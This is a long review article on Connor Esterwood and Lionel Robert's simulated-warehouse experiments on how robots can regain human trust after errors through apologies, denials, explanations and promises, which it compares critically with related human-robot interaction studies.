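# Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert on repairing human trust after robot failures

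## How did Esterwood and Robert study trust in robots that fail?

Human–robot trust repair is the study of how a robot might regain a person's trust after it makes a mistake. It belongs to human–robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots work and communicate. From 2021, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan published a series of online experiments in which a simulated warehouse robot brought people the wrong box and then apologised, denied fault, explained itself or promised to do better. Robert, a professor at Michigan's School of Information, supervised Esterwood's doctorate, and Esterwood became an assistant professor at Wayne State University in 2025, as Hindi reported in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025).

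Esterwood and Robert worry that people may give up on a robot too early. A robot that brings the wrong item may bring the right one after a software update or more practice, but only if someone is still willing to work with it. In *Robot* (2023), a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information, Esterwood warned that a robot that has adapted after a mistake may never get the chance to show it. Robert said that workers who try to get round a robot they distrust may do their own jobs worse and could lose them.

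Esterwood describes two aims for the research in an overview, *Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*. The first is to find out which way of repairing trust suits which user in which setting. The second, longer-term aim is to develop a theoretical model of how trust repair works.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Esterwood and Robert's 2022 paper *Having the Right Attitude* takes its definition of trust from a 1995 paper on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman: the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control the other. A warehouse worker who loads a robot's boxes without reading the labels is trusting the robot in this sense.

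Trustworthiness is how far the robot seems to deserve that trust. In 2021 Esterwood and Robert, in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, divided it into three parts:

- **Ability** is the robot's perceived competence.
- **Integrity** is its perceived honesty and adherence to principles.
- **Benevolence** is its perceived concern for the person, over and above any interest of its own.

The questionnaires record only how benevolent the robot seems. People do answer such questions, even about a robot that picks boxes.

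On this account, a person first judges how trustworthy the robot is, and that judgment largely determines how much they trust it. Somebody may still think a robot very competent but refuse to depend on it because one mistake would be ruinous. The three parts of trustworthiness can also change separately. A wrong box is mostly evidence about ability, while a false excuse for it is evidence about integrity, so a robot could in principle repair one part and damage another with the same sentence.

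### Four ways to respond to a mistake

A trust violation is an event that lowers trust, and trust repair is the robot's attempt to restore it. Esterwood and Robert borrowed four repair strategies from research on trust between people. No strategy had clearly worked best in earlier studies of human-robot interaction. Of seven such studies of apologies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed in 2022, three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect and one found that they did harm. Those studies used different robots, tasks and mistakes, which is a good reason to test all four strategies on the same task.

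In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, a summary of the doctoral project, Esterwood (2023) proposes a mechanism for each strategy. An apology expresses regret and should work by forgiving, meaning that the person still thinks the robot got it wrong but stops holding the mistake against it. A promise commits to doing better and should work by forgetting, in the sense that it moves attention from what the robot did to what it will do. An explanation gives the reason for the failure and should work by informing, since a person who understands why something went wrong has a better idea of what to expect next. A denial rejects the blame and usually puts it somewhere else. Esterwood calls its mechanism misinforming because a denial relies largely on inaccurate information.

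These are hypotheses. The scheme makes the strategies easy to tell apart, but a high rating after an apology does not show that anyone forgave the robot. In 2023 Esterwood described the mechanisms as largely unexplored and planned a further study of whether particular strategies affect how people judge a robot's ability, integrity or benevolence, and whether those effects last through repeated mistakes.

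### Ten boxes in a simulated warehouse

To study trust repair, Esterwood needed a robot that would fail at planned times. The Warehouse Robot Interaction Sim, a program built in the video game software Unreal Engine, provided one. Participants see a warehouse from behind a table and can look around but not walk. Monitors on the table show a serial number, the time spent on each box and a running score.

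The robot is the "picker" and the participant is the "checker". The robot takes a box from a pile and holds it out. The participant compares the number on the box with the number on the monitor and approves or rejects the box. The robot puts approved boxes on a conveyor belt and sets rejected ones aside. The task ends after ten boxes. The 2021 experiment used two robot bodies, a generic mechanical arm and a more human-like machine modelled on Pepper, a commercial robot, but both did the same job equally well.

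In the 2022 experiment, the robot brought every participant the wrong box at boxes 3, 6 and 9, so it was right 70% of the time. Esterwood and Robert based this rate on a meta-analysis of alert systems by Rein and colleagues, which found that automation improves performance only when its reliability is above 67%. A robot that was wrong much more often would not have been worth using, whatever it said about its errors. Esterwood and Robert chose three errors rather than one because an imperfect robot will normally fail more than once, and because a participant could easily overlook a single error.

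After each wrong box, the robot made a short statement, with audio and subtitles. Each participant heard only one strategy, so a person in the apology group heard the same apology three times.

| Strategy | The robot's statement | Acknowledgement of the error | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | Explicit | None |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | None | An unnamed "something else" |
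| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | Explicit | None |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | Implied | None |

The wording matters, especially for the explanation. Esterwood and Robert define an explanation as giving the reason why something happened, but "I see, that was the wrong serial number" gives no reason. It tells participants that the numbers do not match, which they have just found out by comparing them. If explanations work by informing people, this one offered almost no information, and the results for the "explanation" group are really results for a bare acknowledgement of the error. The experiments did not test whether a robot that reported a cause, such as a smudged label or two boxes stacked in the wrong order, would do better or worse.

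Participants can, by contrast, check the denial and find it false, because the monitor shows one number and the box another. The robot keeps its promise about "next time" if the words are taken literally, because the box after each error is always correct. But participants who take "next time" to mean "from now on" will see the promise broken at box 6 and again at box 9.

In 2022, Esterwood and Robert also included a no-repair condition, in which the robot made the same three mistakes and said nothing. The 2021 experiment had no such condition, so it could rank the four strategies against one another but could not show that any was better than silence.

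Esterwood and Robert released the simulator as open-source software through a public record for *The Warehouse Robot Interaction Sim* (2023). In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) proposed using it to compare humorous apologies with ordinary ones.

### Who took part, and what a mistake cost them

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short paid tasks. The 2021 paper covers the first 164 participants in a study that was still running, with 19 to 24 in each of its eight groups. The 2022 experiment had 100 participants, with 20 in each of five groups. With groups this small, a modest difference between two strategies could easily go undetected.

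Every participant began with a practice round containing one correct and one incorrect box, with instructions on how to respond to each. Attention-check questions appeared at random points, and a wrong answer ended the session. Esterwood and Robert excluded 37 people this way in 2021. Participants earned at least $15 an hour, or roughly $4 to $6 for a session of 15 to 25 minutes.

The robot's mistakes had little effect on what participants stood to gain or lose. In 2022, participants gained a point for loading a correct box and lost one for loading an incorrect box, while rejecting a box left the score unchanged. Someone who checked every number properly would finish with seven points, compared with ten if the robot had made no mistakes. In a later experiment, Esterwood and Robert also gave a point for catching a wrong box, so the same careful participant would finish with ten points despite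 the robot's errors. The 2021 description of the scoring is contradictory, because a correct box earns a point but correctly accepting a box earns nothing. In 2021, the points did not affect pay and were there to keep people interested. The later experiment offered a $5 bonus for the highest scores.

So a wrong box made an attentive participant lose a few seconds and, under one of the scoring rules, the chance of a point. Nobody was hurt or faced consequences at work. One could reasonably doubt that this counts as a violation of trust.

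Esterwood and Robert checked whether the errors lowered trust by comparing people whose robot made the three errors in silence with people whose robot made none. Trust, as measured by a questionnaire, fell further in the silent-error group each time, by 1.08 points after the first error, 0.93 after the second and 1.00 after the third. All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the errors were mild, and results from misplaced boxes may not carry over to more serious failures, such as a robot dropping something on a person's foot.

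Esterwood and Robert were concerned that people would stop using robots or work around them, but their experiments measured trust by what people reported. Participants in the simulator could approve or reject a box, but could not send the robot away and fetch the boxes themselves, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep relying on the robot if they had a choice.

### Two outcomes, measured at different times

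Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness with a nine-item questionnaire covering ability, integrity and benevolence. In the 2021 experiment, participants filled it in once, after the tenth box. By then they had seen three errors, heard three statements and watched the robot get seven boxes right, so the rating reflected all of these together. With no rating from before the first error, the researchers could compare groups but could not track whether each person's opinion of the robot fell and recovered. Esterwood later named the single measurement as a limitation of the early work.

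In the 2022 experiment, Esterwood and Robert measured trust with a shorter questionnaire of three items. Participants answered it six times, after boxes 2, 5 and 8, just before each error, and after boxes 3, 6 and 9, once the robot had made its mistake and its statement. The researchers subtracted the "before" score from the "after" score to get the change for each error. They counted any rise as zero because they wanted to study losses of trust.

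Participants gave no trust rating between the wrong box and the apology, so the "after" score already includes the effect of the robot's statement, and there is no measure of how far trust dropped before the robot spoke. The apology's effect has to be estimated from how much further trust fell among people whose robot stayed silent.

In an invented example, a participant rates trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and the robot apologises after every error.

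| Error | Trust before | Trust after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (box 3) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Second (box 6) | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Third (box 9) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Each drop is smaller than the one before. Between errors the robot gets two boxes right and trust rises a little, by 0.5 the first time and 0.2 the second. But the participant's trust starts at 6 and ends at 4.4, a fall of 1.6 points. It would be accurate to report both that the drop was reduced, based on the last column, and that trust was not restored, based on the first and final scores. The distinction matters when reading the pair's best-known result, that three mistakes left the robot's trustworthiness less than fully repaired.

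The drops could shrink even if the apologies did nothing, because a person who has already lost trust has less left to lose and, by box 9, may well expect another mistake. Suppose a similar participant's robot says nothing after its first error, and their trust falls from 6 to 4.5. That is a drop of 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 for the participant whose robot apologised. A half-point difference between whole groups would be evidence that the apology helped, even though the people who heard it still trusted the robot less than they did one box earlier.

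## Can a robot win back trust after three mistakes?

In Esterwood and Robert's 2023 warehouse experiment, none of the four repair strategies fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Robert linked the result to the adage "three strikes and you're out", and other researchers now cite it as a limit on trust repair. But the experiment can't show that the third mistake is a turning point, and studies that measured trust after every failure suggest that most of the loss of trust follows the first one.

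### Which strategy did best in 2021?

In the 2021 experiment, Esterwood and Robert tested whether the 164 participants' ratings of the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence differed more between the four strategies than chance would explain. The F value in the table compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and would be close to 1 if the choice of strategy had no effect.

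| Rating | Effect of strategy | Highest-rated strategy | Significant differences between strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | F = 1.80, not significant | None stood out | None |
| Integrity | F = 4.54, significant | Explanation | Explanation above denial; promise above apology |
| Benevolence | F = 5.47, significant | Promise | Promise above explanation and denial; apology above denial |

So the robot's statement affected how honest and how caring it seemed, but had no detectable effect on how competent it seemed.

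The explanation's good score on integrity is a little surprising, because the statement gave no reason for the error. Perhaps participants rated it well because it plainly admitted the error, and rated the denial lower because they could see that it was false. But the apology admitted the error just as openly and still scored lower on integrity than the promise, so honesty about the mistake can't fully explain the scores.

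Esterwood and Robert suggest that the strategies may work by repairing integrity and benevolence rather than ability. This is plausible, since nothing the robot says changes the fact that it got three boxes out of ten wrong, but the evidence is weak. The experiment had no silent robot, so all four statements could have raised ability ratings by the same amount without the comparison showing a difference. The ability questions were also less consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.72, against 0.94 for benevolence and 0.93 for integrity), which makes a real difference harder to detect.

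Esterwood and Robert also note that benevolence scores were mostly higher than the other two, and take this as a hint that repair works mainly through benevolence. A simpler explanation is that picking the wrong box is poor evidence that a robot doesn't care about you, so there was less damage to perceived benevolence to repair.

The ranking has the same weakness: promises may have beaten denials because promises help, because denials do harm, or both.

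### Does a human-like robot get more forgiveness?

One of the two robots in the 2021 experiment looked much more human than the other. In a database that scores robots on how human they look, Pepper scores 42.17 and an arm similar to the one simulated in the experiment scores 6.08.

The effect of each strategy on integrity depended on which robot used it (p = 0.014, meaning chance alone would produce an interaction this strong about 14 times in 1,000). For benevolence, the interaction was not significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off (p = 0.086).

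The form of this interaction is much less clear. Explanations got the highest integrity ratings for the human-like robot, and promises did best for the arm. Promises from the human-like robot got the lowest integrity ratings of all. Esterwood and Robert call these patterns "non-significant trends". The strategies seem to work differently for the two robots, but the study, with about 20 people in each group, was too small to establish which strategies are responsible.

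The University of Michigan's 2021 press release, *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?*, omitted this caution and reported that trust was easier to restore when a human-like robot gave explanations. A designer who read only the release might choose a humanoid body because of a pattern that could easily be due to chance.

Newer evidence suggests that a robot's errors can be more damaging when it has a human-like manner. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk to a real Pepper robot that either gestured and nodded or kept still. Both versions later interrupted the men and argued illogically. Reported trust fell for both, but only the loss of trust in the expressive robot affected people's decisions, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

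### The "Three Strikes" study

Esterwood and Robert published *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2023. Esterwood's 2023 summary of the doctoral project and the university's press release give the paper's main results. The experiment tested the same four strategies with 240 participants.

According to Esterwood, no strategy fully repaired perceptions of the robot's ability or integrity after three errors. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective. The University of Michigan School of Information said more broadly that no strategy fully repaired trustworthiness.

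Neither account gives the scores, so "not fully repaired" could describe a robot that regained nine-tenths of what it had lost or one that regained almost nothing. Esterwood's summary leaves benevolence out of its statement about incomplete repair, but it doesn't report that benevolence recovered.

Denials did poorly, as they had in the 2021 study. The other differences found in 2021 do not seem to have recurred, as explanations no longer stood out on integrity, nor promises on benevolence. I think the 2021 ranking is a weak reason to choose an apology, an explanation or a promise over the other two.

 

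### Is the third mistake really the limit?

Robert was fairly careful in the press release, saying the result pointed to "a possible limit" on when trust can be fully restored. Later papers have been less careful. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) says *Three Strikes* supports a "limit to repair". *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) says apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore ability and integrity as violations accumulate.

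Participants in *Three Strikes* rated trustworthiness only once, so the study can't show whether attempts to repair trust gradually become less effective or whether they stop working after three mistakes. In the invented example below, a robot's rating starts at 6 out of 7 and ends at 4.5.

| Invented pattern | After first error | After second error | After third error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third error is decisive | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
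| Every error does equal damage | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| The first error does all the damage | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A single questionnaire at the end gives 4.5 in every case. The slogan would be right only if trust followed the pattern in the top row, since in the bottom row one mistake is enough to lose trust.

The warehouse robot also gives the same response after every error, and people may get tired of hearing it. A robot that apologised for the first error and explained the next might do better. In 2023 Esterwood knew of no study that had varied the order of strategies, and planned one.

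Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, collected the ratings needed to test the slogan. They had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a real one-armed robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 6.66 after the error-free first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. It changed little after that, with no detectable difference between the second and third failures (p = 0.72).

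That looks much more like the bottom row of the table than the top one. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), where trust fell most sharply after the first failure.

The tangram study is an imperfect test. Each participant's robot ignored one failure, vaguely acknowledged another, and apologised for and explained a third, in varying order. The flat average therefore mixes very different responses, and 54 people are too few to rule out a small extra drop in trust at the third failure. But the type of failure and the robot's response both clearly affected trust. Misplaced and dropped pieces did more damage than freezing, and for those errors either kind of acknowledgement was better than silence. Counting failures alone misses these differences and treats a brief pause the same as a botched job.

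Trust can also fail to recover fully after fewer than three errors. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. In each task it succeeded once, failed once, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Unlike Esterwood and Robert, they measured trust between the failure and the apology.

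In the delivery task, trust on a 100-point scale fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when the robot failed and rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In the counting task, the recovery was 38%. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, which fits the idea that an apology does little to restore perceived ability.

Naderi and colleagues gave every participant the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Even so, less than half of the lost trust came back after each failure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a robot can make two mistakes without a lasting loss of trust.

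### What happens when the robot has time to recover?

The warehouse robot made an error at every third box, as in the 2021 experiment, so it got only two boxes right between errors and one after the last. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that the robot in *Three Strikes* may have failed again before trust had time to return.

Their own experiment gave trust more time to recover. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. It told half of the players only "I'm busy", and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. It came back after 30 seconds and caused no further trouble. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

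| Robot's response | Trust before refusal | Just after refusal | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Gave its reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. It helped more later, and by the end of the game the players who had heard it trusted the robot almost as much as before. A single rating taken right after the refusal would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

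The results look less impressive on a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Trust fell by 6.35 points among players who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who heard the reason. Webb and colleagues treat only the first fall as significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

The firefighting robot also had a good reason for refusing and explained it, whereas a robot that picks up the wrong box in the warehouse has no such excuse. The experiment shows that trust can return after one violation if the robot explains itself and then works well, but not that it would return after three real mistakes.

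### When does a promise help?

A promise depends on later performance more than the other strategies do. *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs* (Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, 2023) compared a promise with silence, using unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) that drive themselves and ask a person for help at obstacles. Twenty people in a driving simulator supervised two vehicles while playing a simple game. Each vehicle once stopped for no reason and failed to ask for help. This failure mattered slightly more than a wrong box, because delays could reduce a bonus of up to $15.

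For half of the participants, the vehicle then said, "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time." These participants rated the vehicle's benevolence 1.37 points higher than those whose vehicle stayed silent did, after adjustment for prior attitudes and experience. The differences in ability (0.06 points) and integrity (0.33) were not significant. Overall trustworthiness was 0.59 points higher, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

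The promise made the vehicles seem more caring, but there was no sign that it made them seem better at driving. This agrees with the 2021 result for benevolence, but each group had only ten people. The plausible range for the effect on integrity is from a fall of 0.86 points to a rise of 1.52, so the study can't rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss.

Each vehicle made one promise and never broke it. Nesset and colleagues studied broken promises in an online experiment where a robot's words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. Trust was significantly lower when the robot made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology.

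This seems to conflict with *Three Strikes*, where promises did about as well as apologies despite the repeated errors. The wording may explain the difference, because the warehouse robot's promise covered only "next time" and some participants may not have thought the robot broke it.

The Automotive Research Center's *Situation awareness (SA) and Trust Repair in Multi-Agent Human-Automation Teams*, a page about the Michigan project behind the vehicle study, recommends promises only when a machine is likely to improve and its errors are likely to be rare. It also says that repeated promises did not restore trust, but the published vehicle experiment did not test them, so Nesset and colleagues provide better support for this advice.

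In the press release, Esterwood concluded more broadly from *Three Strikes* that a robot should be sure it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust, or it may lose that trust for good. This is sensible for promises, because a robot that can't yet do the job shouldn't promise to do it properly next time.

It is less convincing as a rule for every strategy. In the tangram study, ignoring an obvious error reduced people's trust in the robot, so a robot that says nothing while it is still learning may make things worse. The warning about permanent loss also goes further than the evidence. To test it, researchers would have to let people watch the robot work without errors for a long time after its third mistake, then ask again how much they trust it.

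## Does the answer depend on who is working with the robot?

It probably does, but the evidence is too limited to say which strategy suits which person. Esterwood and Robert found that promises worked better for people who liked working with robots, though only after the second of three errors. In a larger experiment, they found that apologies worked better for people who thought the robot could have feelings. General readiness to trust machines had the most consistent effect, but it is more useful for predicting how much trust a person will lose than for choosing what the robot should say.

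### Why might liking robots matter?

In the 2022 experiment, Esterwood and Robert tested whether attitude toward robots is a moderator, a factor that changes how well a repair strategy works. They suspected that differences between people might explain why earlier studies of apologies had conflicting results. Before the warehouse task, the 100 participants answered six questions, such as whether they would enjoy working with a robot or prefer to work with one.

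The prediction came from cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when new information contradicts a belief. They can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief or making the contradiction seem smaller, and they tend to do whichever takes less effort.

Suppose a robot hands the wrong box to someone who likes robots. A promise makes it easy for them to go on liking robots, because it suggests this one will get it right next time. An explanation also helps, because it gives a reason for this particular failure. An apology makes the good opinion harder to keep, because the robot has admitted fault. A denial is no better, because it casts doubt on the robot's honesty as well as its competence. Someone who expected little from the robot has less of a contradiction to resolve between what they expected and what happened.

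Esterwood and Robert therefore predicted that promises and explanations would work better than apologies and denials for people with positive attitudes. They also expected every strategy to weaken as the robot made more errors, whatever the person's attitude, because people would eventually have to acknowledge the robot's actual record.

The argument is weakest on apologies. A promise to do better next time also implies that the robot did badly, and many people think better of someone who admits a mistake. If robot enthusiasts had responded best to apologies, dissonance theory could have explained that too.

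### Promises after the second error

When Esterwood and Robert ignored differences in attitude, the amount of trust people lost did not differ significantly among the four repair groups and the no-repair group after any of the three errors. The difference came closest to significance after the first error (p = 0.063).

An average can hide opposite effects, as in this invented example:

| Person | Trust lost after a promise | Trust lost after silence |
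|---|---|---|
| Likes robots | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Dislikes robots | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The promise helps one person and harms the other, so on average it seems to do nothing. Statisticians call this an interaction.

Esterwood and Robert found that, after the robot's second error, the effect of the repair strategy on trust depended on people's attitude toward robots (F(4, 89) = 2.81, p = 0.030). This dependence was not significant after the first error (p = 0.686) or the third (p = 0.977). Among people who heard promises, those who liked robots more lost less trust after the second error (p = 0.001). This link between attitude and trust differed significantly from that in the denial group (p = 0.023) and, only just, from that in the no-repair group (p = 0.049). It did not differ significantly between any other two groups.

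The predicted benefit of explanations did not appear. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the robot's "explanation" gave no reason that people could use to defend their good opinion of robots. Promises and apologies also did not differ significantly, which is a bigger problem because, under the theory, they should have opposite effects on people who like robots.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result for promises. Each group had only 20 people, so one or two unusual participants could substantially change the link between attitude and trust. Esterwood and Robert also tested each error separately, which gave them three chances to find a significant result. A common correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by three, and the result (p = 0.030) is not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.017. However, an overall test covering all three errors found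 that the combined effect of attitude and strategy changed from one error to the next (p = 0.02), so the result doesn't depend entirely on picking the best of three tests.

Even if the result is real, dissonance may not be the cause. Esterwood and Robert did not measure it, and people who like robots may just find a robot's promise easier to believe.

The timing is also hard to explain. Esterwood and Robert expected repair to work best after the first error. They suggest that people are still deciding how much to trust the robot at the first error, have decided by the second, and start to reconsider at the third. On this account, a robot's statement can influence people only once they have settled on a level of trust. But they proposed this after seeing the data, and a similar explanation would fit almost any result. If the effect had appeared at the third error, one could say that people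 need two errors to make up their minds.

In a later summary, Esterwood wrote that repairs significantly affected trust only after the second error. This slightly overstates the result, since the strategies made no significant difference on average even after that error.

Esterwood and Robert also suggest that attitudes toward robots could explain the mixed results for apologies, because apologies might always help some people and always harm others. Their own data give little support to this, since attitude did not detectably change how well apologies worked. They say denials are likely to work better than apologies among people who dislike robots, but the link between attitude and trust did not differ significantly between the denial and apology groups.

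A small comparison with a real robot was inconclusive. Naderi and colleagues, whose four-legged robot apologised after failing to deliver bricks or count stock, compared the five participants with the most positive attitudes towards robots with the five with the most negative. In the delivery task, the apology left the positive group's trust about the same and lowered the negative group's trust further, so the recovery in average trust must have come from the 20 people in between. Some in the negative group said that on a building site they would rather have immediate action than an apology. With five people in each group, these results are only anecdotal, but they don't suggest that apologies work steadily better or steadily worse the more a person likes robots.

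### Does it help if the robot seems to have feelings?

Esterwood and Robert tested a different moderator in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), with 400 participants in five groups of 80. In three groups, the warehouse robot made three errors and followed each with an apology, a denial or a promise, depending on the group. The study did not test explanations. In the two control groups, the robot either made the same errors and said nothing about them or made no errors.

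Esterwood and Robert tested whether people's beliefs about the robot's mind affected how well trust repair worked. After the practice round, participants answered 11 questions about whether the robot could have feelings, such as fear, pain or regret, and six about its capacity for intentions, including planning, learning and self-control. Esterwood and Robert expected both beliefs to make repair more effective, because an apology should seem sincere only to people who think the robot can feel sorry, and a promise should be believable only to those who think it can intend to change.

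The table gives the results for feelings. A positive number means that people who saw more capacity for feeling in the robot lost less trust when it made a mistake. The p value comes from a test of whether the number differs from zero.

| Robot's response | Difference in trust change for each extra point of perceived feelings | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | +0.44 | Below 0.001 |
| Denial | +0.32 | Below 0.001 |
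| Silence | +0.15 | 0.11 |
| Promise | −0.01 | 0.91 |

If the robot apologises, someone who rates its capacity to feel two points higher than another person does will lose about 0.88 points less trust. If it stays silent, the difference is only 0.30 points. An apology therefore helps more with people who believe more strongly that the robot can feel. These figures don't show how strong that belief must be before an apology works better than silence.

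Esterwood and Robert conclude that both apologies and denials work better for people who think the robot could have feelings. The evidence for apologies is fairly good, because the link between perceived feelings and trust was clearly stronger after an apology than after silence (p = 0.025). The link was not clearly stronger after a denial (p = 0.147), so people who thought the robot could have feelings may have been a little more forgiving whatever it did, and the denial may have added nothing.

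Whether people saw the robot as capable of intentions made no detectable difference to how well any repair strategy worked. For promises, where an effect seemed most likely, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from −0.31 to 0.55. That range includes an effect as large as the one that perceiving the robot as capable of feelings had on apologies. Esterwood and Robert suggest that a robot that seems able to choose its actions may also seem more to blame for its mistakes. This might cancel out any gain from a more believable promise, but the experiment did not measure blame.

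The sample was larger than in 2022, but Esterwood and Robert removed and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, more than two in five of the roughly 700 they recruited. Some checks came during the task, after people had joined a group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable if one lost more people than another. The people who remained were also unusually attentive, perhaps more so than a tired worker at the end of a shift.

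### Do apologies wear out?

Esterwood and Robert report that, for people who thought the robot could have feelings, apologies and denials stayed effective through all three errors. They say this contradicts earlier research suggesting that repair stops working after repeated violations.

Esterwood and Robert tested for a decline by checking whether their statistical model fitted the data better when the strategies' effects could change from one error to the next. It did not (p = 0.29). The result was less clear when the combined effects of strategy and beliefs about the robot's mind could change (p = 0.07). The study found no decline but can't rule one out, and it is uncertain whether denials had any benefit that could decline.

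The conflict with *Three Strikes* is smaller than it sounds, because an apology can reduce each loss of trust without fully restoring trust. Across all groups whose robot made errors, trust fell by 0.14 points less at the second error than at the first (p = 0.02). This fits the evidence from the tangram experiment that the first failure damages trust the most.

### Should designers make robots seem to have feelings?

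Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as capable of feeling. Other researchers had found that giving a robot a friendly manner or describing it in terms of its social value can have this effect.

However, the experiment does not show that this would work. Esterwood and Robert randomly assigned who would hear an apology, but they only measured what people believed about the robot's mind. People who think a warehouse robot can feel may differ from others in many ways, such as being more forgiving, knowing less about robots, or tending to give high ratings on questionnaires. If one of these differences explains the result, persuading a sceptic that the robot has feelings would not make its apology more effective.

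To find out, researchers would have to assign the beliefs to participants. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, though the bot in their experiment made no mistakes or apologies. They told 150 people that a bot either could or could not feel pain, and that it either could or could not plan its actions and control itself. Participants then decided how much money to give the bot in two games. In one, the money was a gift. In the other, the amount tripled and the bot chose how much to return, so sending money showed trust.

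People gave larger gifts to bots that could supposedly feel, but did not trust them more. They placed more trust in bots that could supposedly plan and control themselves. This is almost the reverse of the warehouse result, where perceived feelings mattered and perceived intentions did not. Perhaps accepting an apology is more like being generous than like relying on a prediction of what a machine will do next. Nobody has tested this by assigning people different beliefs about a robot's mind and then having the robot fail and apologise.

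Even if the approach worked, it might be wrong to use it. Esterwood and Robert warn that encouraging people to believe a robot has feelings may be deceptive, and cite scholars who argue that robots cannot have emotions. They add that if a robot apologises convincingly but can't do the job any better, people may rely on it when they shouldn't, and could get hurt. They think the ethical questions depend too much on the setting for one simple rule to settle them.

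The danger is greater with denials. The warehouse robot's denial was false, so designing the robot to make the denial more convincing would mean using one false belief to support another.

### Are trusting people easier to win back?

In the 2022 experiment, people's general readiness to trust was significantly related to how much trust they lost after each of the three errors (p = 0.008 or lower each time), while their attitude alone was not significantly related to the loss after any of them. Esterwood and Robert measured general readiness to trust with six questions adapted from a questionnaire about trust in automation.

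In the 2023 study, people who were more ready to trust lost more trust when the robot failed, by about 0.38 points for each extra point on the readiness scale. They may have trusted the robot more to begin with, and so had more trust to lose. For example, someone whose trust drops from 6.5 to 5 has lost more than someone whose trust drops from 4 to 3.5, but still trusts the robot more.

*Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch* (2024) offers some support for this. 152 people judged humans and robots in scenes involving comforting touch. Those who were readier to trust technology saw the robot as more trustworthy, while those who were readier to trust other people gave the humans higher ratings. A robot's designers would therefore learn more by asking people how readily they trust technology than how readily they trust other people.

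Esterwood and Robert used people's readiness to trust only to adjust their other results. They did not test whether trusting people respond better to some strategies than to others. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) tested this in a laboratory in *Would You Trust Me Now?*. People played cooperative games with a real Pepper robot, which either played badly or cheated, and then apologised, denied fault or offered compensation.

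People with a strong general disposition to trust were more receptive to apologies. Denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation, whether the robot had played badly or cheated. This adds to the warehouse experiments' evidence against denials, and it comes from people who sat with a physical robot.

The effect of disposition was narrower than this suggests. In a 2024 master's thesis with the same title, Mélot-Chesnel reported that disposition made no difference on most of the questionnaires, but did affect how willing people were to work with the robot again. Very trusting people were far more willing when the robot had apologised. This result needs repeating, because when researchers test many outcomes, one may well show an effect by chance. But willingness to work with the robot again is especially useful to measure, because Esterwood and Robert mainly worry that people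 will give up on robots that could improve.

Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf recommend that robots assess how trusting a person is. At present, a robot with that information would have some reason to apologise to the most trusting people, but very little evidence to guide what it says to anyone else.

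## Does trust repair work well enough to use, and when should a robot attempt it?

On average, people trust a robot slightly more when it responds to a mistake than when it stays silent, but Esterwood thinks the difference is too small to be useful. Some recent experiments with fuller responses, such as reporting that someone has fixed the fault or offering compensation, have had more encouraging results. A robot nearly always has good reason to admit a mistake. Whether it should also try to win back trust depends on whether it can now do the job.

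### Why did the early studies disagree?

Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022), narrowed 566 search results to 22 studies. Every strategy had at least one study in its favour and one against.

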